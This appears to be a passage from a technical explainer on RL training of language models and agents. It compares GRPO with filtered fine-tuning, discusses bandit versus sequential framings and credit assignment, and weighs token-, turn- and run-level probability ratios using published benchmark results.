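Under these conditions, writing an answer token by token amounts to making one large choice. In contextual bandit terms, the question is the context and the finished answer is the arm.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO by dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model and assuming that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limits. When answers are graded 0 or 1, all correct answers to a question have the same positive advantage and all wrong answers have the same negative one. The update therefore raises the probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers the probability of tokens in wrong ones. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, because a verifier sorts the model's own answers and the model trains on them.

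Their experiments compare GRPO with versions of filtered training that weight correct and wrong answers equally. These versions differ from GRPO mainly in the weights and keep several of its other parts, including fresh samples from the current model, probability ratios, clipping and the removal of groups with identical grades. If two of ten answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer +2 and each wrong one −0.5, so the total weights of correct and wrong answers balance. With weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the wrong answers have four times as much total weight as the correct ones.

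The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models, which wrote five answers per question in training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Filtered, correct and wrong answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
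| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

GRPO and filtered training on both kinds of answer gave similar results in three of the four columns. In the fourth, GRPO led by 5.5 points, more than sampling error would normally produce on a 1,000-problem test. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 82.4% with GRPO and 83.7% with filtered training, and Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% and 91.5%, respectively.

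GSM8K is a weak test of the difference between the methods. The smaller Qwen model started near 0% and reached 55.3% after training only on its wrong answers. It could probably solve many of the problems already and mainly had to learn the expected answer format.

Samineni and colleagues describe GRPO as supervised learning, but the similarity equally supports describing their alternative, the filtered method, as reinforcement learning. The filtered method gives a success a weight of +0.5 and a failure a weight of −0.5, which is the grade minus a baseline of 0.5. Apart from the dropped groups and the scaling for length, it is therefore a policy gradient with a constant baseline.

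### The premises in agent tasks

None of these experiments includes an environment that responds to actions. The next table applies the four premises to a mathematics answer and to an agent that repairs software.

| Premise | Single mathematics answer | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains only the question and the model's own tokens | Yes | No, it also contains command output |
| The action determines the next state | Yes | Only within a turn |
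| The only reward comes at the end | Yes | Yes, if the verifier runs once |
| Every token gets the same credit | With GRPO | With GRPO |

The agent's task is still sequential, not a bandit problem, even though the reward is terminal. In the example of the bug with two possible causes, the best fixed sequence of actions succeeds 60% of the time and the best history-dependent policy succeeds 100% of the time. The policy does better only because it can use the reply to *inspect*, which the agent cannot choose. But on a mathematics problem, the model receives no new information while it writes. If the verifier is deterministic, some fixed answer to each problem does as well as any policy.

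The agent does not know which fixed sequence of actions will repair a particular bug, even though the bug's cause is already settled and such a sequence exists. A model could memorize the correct patch for every issue in its training set and stop inspecting, but this would not help with a new issue whose text fits two causes.

Deterministic transitions do not reduce the task to a bandit problem either. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models text games as POMDPs with deterministic transitions. The command "go south" always has the same effect in a given state, but the player does not see the full state and has to read the game's reply to find out where the command leads.

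*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) distinguishes state changes within a turn from those at its end. Within a turn, each token only extends the text, so the next state is certain. After the turn's last token, the environment adds text that the agent could not fully predict.

This changes how credit adds up. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, use the fact that, for a single answer, the value of an action equals the value of the state it leads to. The advantages of all the tokens then telescope:

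Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) = r_{T-1} − V(s_0)

The right-hand side needs only the grade and the average success rate on the question. Song, Xu and colleagues prove that an objective based on whole answers has the same unique optimum as a token-by-token objective that requires a value for every state. In their tests on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition, the resulting method scored 50.5%, 11 points above a version of GRPO.

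For an agent, the sum has an extra term for luck:

Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) = r_{T-1} − V(s_0) − luck

Luck is the total amount by which the environment's replies and the final grade turn out better or worse than they do on average. For the bug-fixing agent that inspects half the time, the advantages in a run with a blind *patch A* add up to −0.2. Luck adds +0.4 if the patch passes and −0.6 if it fails, so the grade minus V(s_0) is +0.2 or −0.8. Luck averages to zero over many runs, but it adds noise to any method that compares only whole runs.

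For the same reason, a formula that recovers rewards from a trained model's probabilities works for single answers but not for agents. Oh and colleagues show that with agents, the values at successive steps no longer cancel. They instead recover each action's advantage, which already averages over the possible replies, and use it to score the steps of finished runs.

Equal credit is a property of the training method, not of the task. It gives a valid policy gradient at γ = 1, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms.

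Samineni and colleagues also attribute the growing length of models' answers to equal credit. When they trained on Countdown, wrong answers became longer with GRPO and with filtered training on both correct and wrong answers, but not with training on correct answers alone. The effect depends on GRPO's division by length, which several later methods drop while keeping equal credit.

### Token, turn or whole interaction

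Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one action. Liu, Sims and colleagues distinguish three definitions in their work on GEM:

| One action is | Steps in a run | Discount factor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | Often thousands | Normally 1, because the delays are so long | Can differ by token, but someone has to estimate it |
| A turn | The number of turns | Any value up to 1 | Can differ by turn, with or without rewards along the way |
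| The whole interaction | One | Effectively 1 | One value for the run |

If a run has only one turn, the second and third definitions are the same. *Turn-PPO* (2025) therefore treats the single answer as a special case of its turn-by-turn formulation.

GRPO normally uses the third definition, which rules out a separate return for each turn. A developer can still discount whole runs by multiplying each run's grade by γ^(T−1), the exact weight derived earlier, where T is the number of turns in the run.

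Calling the whole interaction an action is also imprecise, because the environment produces part of it. In the bug example, the run (*inspect*, "cause B", *patch B*, *submit*) always receives a grade of 1, but an agent cannot choose this run if the cause is A. It can only choose *inspect*, and then choose *patch B* if the reply is "cause B". GRPO accounts for this by masking the environment's tokens and computing the probability of each action given the history before it.

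### A policy as one arm

The bandit description is exact for agents if each arm is a policy instead of a run. The agent chooses a complete plan for responding to every possible reply, and the verifier returns a grade whose average over runs is the plan's success rate. This holds for any task that ends after a limited number of turns.

Treating each plan as a separate arm creates a vast number of arms. Suppose an agent takes three actions, each with ten options, and the environment has ten possible replies to each of the first two. There are 1,000 fixed action sequences. But a plan must specify one first action, ten second actions (one for each reply) and a hundred third actions, so there are 10¹¹¹ deterministic plans. A learner that treated them as unrelated arms could never try more than a tiny fraction. With the sequential description, what the agent learns about patching after "cause B"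 can improve every plan that includes an inspection.

Even so, an algorithm can train good agents while comparing only whole runs. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 if a run passed every test and 0 otherwise, and gave every action in a run the same advantage. They used each batch for a single update, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. They also masked the environment's tokens and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. This is close to the simplified update in *RL in Name Only?*.

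A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained in this way completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, and 67.6% of the harder ones. It topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. Pu and colleagues argue that earlier projects had too few runs per task to find successes on hard tasks, and wrongly concluded that final grades were not enough. Their model was allowed more turns and context in tests than in training, so its score is not directly comparable with others on AppWorld.

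*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) gives a more direct comparison in the same environment. It accepts the bandit description for tasks with deterministic transitions and a terminal reward, but models agents as POMDPs. Repeated supervised training on successful runs completed 58.3% of the standard tasks, compared with 58.0% for GRPO. On the harder tasks, GRPO led by 39.5% to 32.8%. The result of Samineni and colleagues therefore carries over to some agent tasks but not to all. (The gains that Golubev and colleagues achieved after their warm-up do not settle the matter, because the warm-up was only one round of filtered training.)

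What the agent learns still depends on the replies it receives, even though the update may resemble supervised learning. The same work reports that its agent learned to avoid open-loop control (carrying out a series of actions without waiting to see their results).

### One objective, several updates

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proves that describing a run in tokens or in turns gives the same objective if γ = 1 and the rewards and stopping rules are the same. The probability of a run is a product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Grouping the token factors by turn does not change the product, so every run keeps its probability and its grade. The gradients also agree:

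∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = Σ_k ∇ log π_θ(a_{t,k} | s_t, a_{t,<k})

The descriptions differ once the program reuses a batch after the policy has changed. The correct ratio for a turn is the product of its token ratios. If each of 100 tokens has become 1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.01, well below a clipping limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the turn is about 2.7. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the small changes, giving 2 here instead of 2.7. The approximation is accurate only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

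Changing the policy also changes which histories the agent reaches. Old runs can predict the gain from an update, but they contain the old policy's histories. Let G be the predicted gain at the level of turns, and let α be the largest change in the probabilities of a turn's possible outputs at any history, measured as total variation distance (0 for no change, 1 for a complete change). For a run of T turns, the bound in *Multiscale Policy Optimization* becomes

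actual gain ≥ G − 2 A_max T(T − 1) α²

where A_max is the largest possible size of an advantage. At T = 1 the penalty is zero, because the old and new policies both act on the same initial history. For a run of 30 turns with A_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.174, so the guarantee requires a predicted gain of more than 17 percentage points in the success rate. This extra term is the formal difference between a one-step choice and a sequential one.

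Predicting the gain with separate token ratios adds a further penalty of

2 A_tok T L(L − 1) α_tok²

where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn, and A_tok and α_tok are the corresponding limits for single tokens. The reason is similar: each token ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the change in the tokens before it. Both results assume exact advantages and a fixed number of turns. They are also worst-case guarantees, so a larger penalty need not mean worse training.

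Experiments have produced conflicting results about which ratio works best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, *Multiscale Policy Optimization* reports that turn ratios beat token ratios by 0.6 to 2.2 points on three sets of search questions. On office tasks, the scores were 15.0% with turn ratios and 13.2% with token ratios. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, token ratios were best. The agent completed 71.3% of the standard AppWorld tasks with token ratios, 64.1% with turn ratios and 53.3% with one ratio for the whole run. The whole-run ratio may have done worst because it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens, and long products can become extreme. If each of 5,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the run is about 148. The two projects differ in their tasks, advantage estimates and handling of the ratios, so neither result establishes which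 ratio is best for other agents.

### Which design choices depend on the sequence

Some choices matter only because the environment replies during the run. These include what to keep in the agent's context from earlier turns, how to mask the environment's tokens and how to save an unfinished run. Rewards after each turn, critics that predict success at turn boundaries and comparisons between steps of different runs also rely on the sequential model, because they assign different credit to different turns.

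Other choices are the same for an agent and for a model that writes a single answer. They include how strict the verifier is, how many runs to do per task, which tasks to select, which baseline to use for whole runs, and whether to divide by the standard deviation or by length.

If developers make only one update per batch, as Pu and colleagues do, all the probability ratios equal 1, and it makes no difference whether the loss treats tokens, turns or whole runs as actions. Developers who reuse batches have to choose one of these scales, and the conflicting results are a reason to test more than one.
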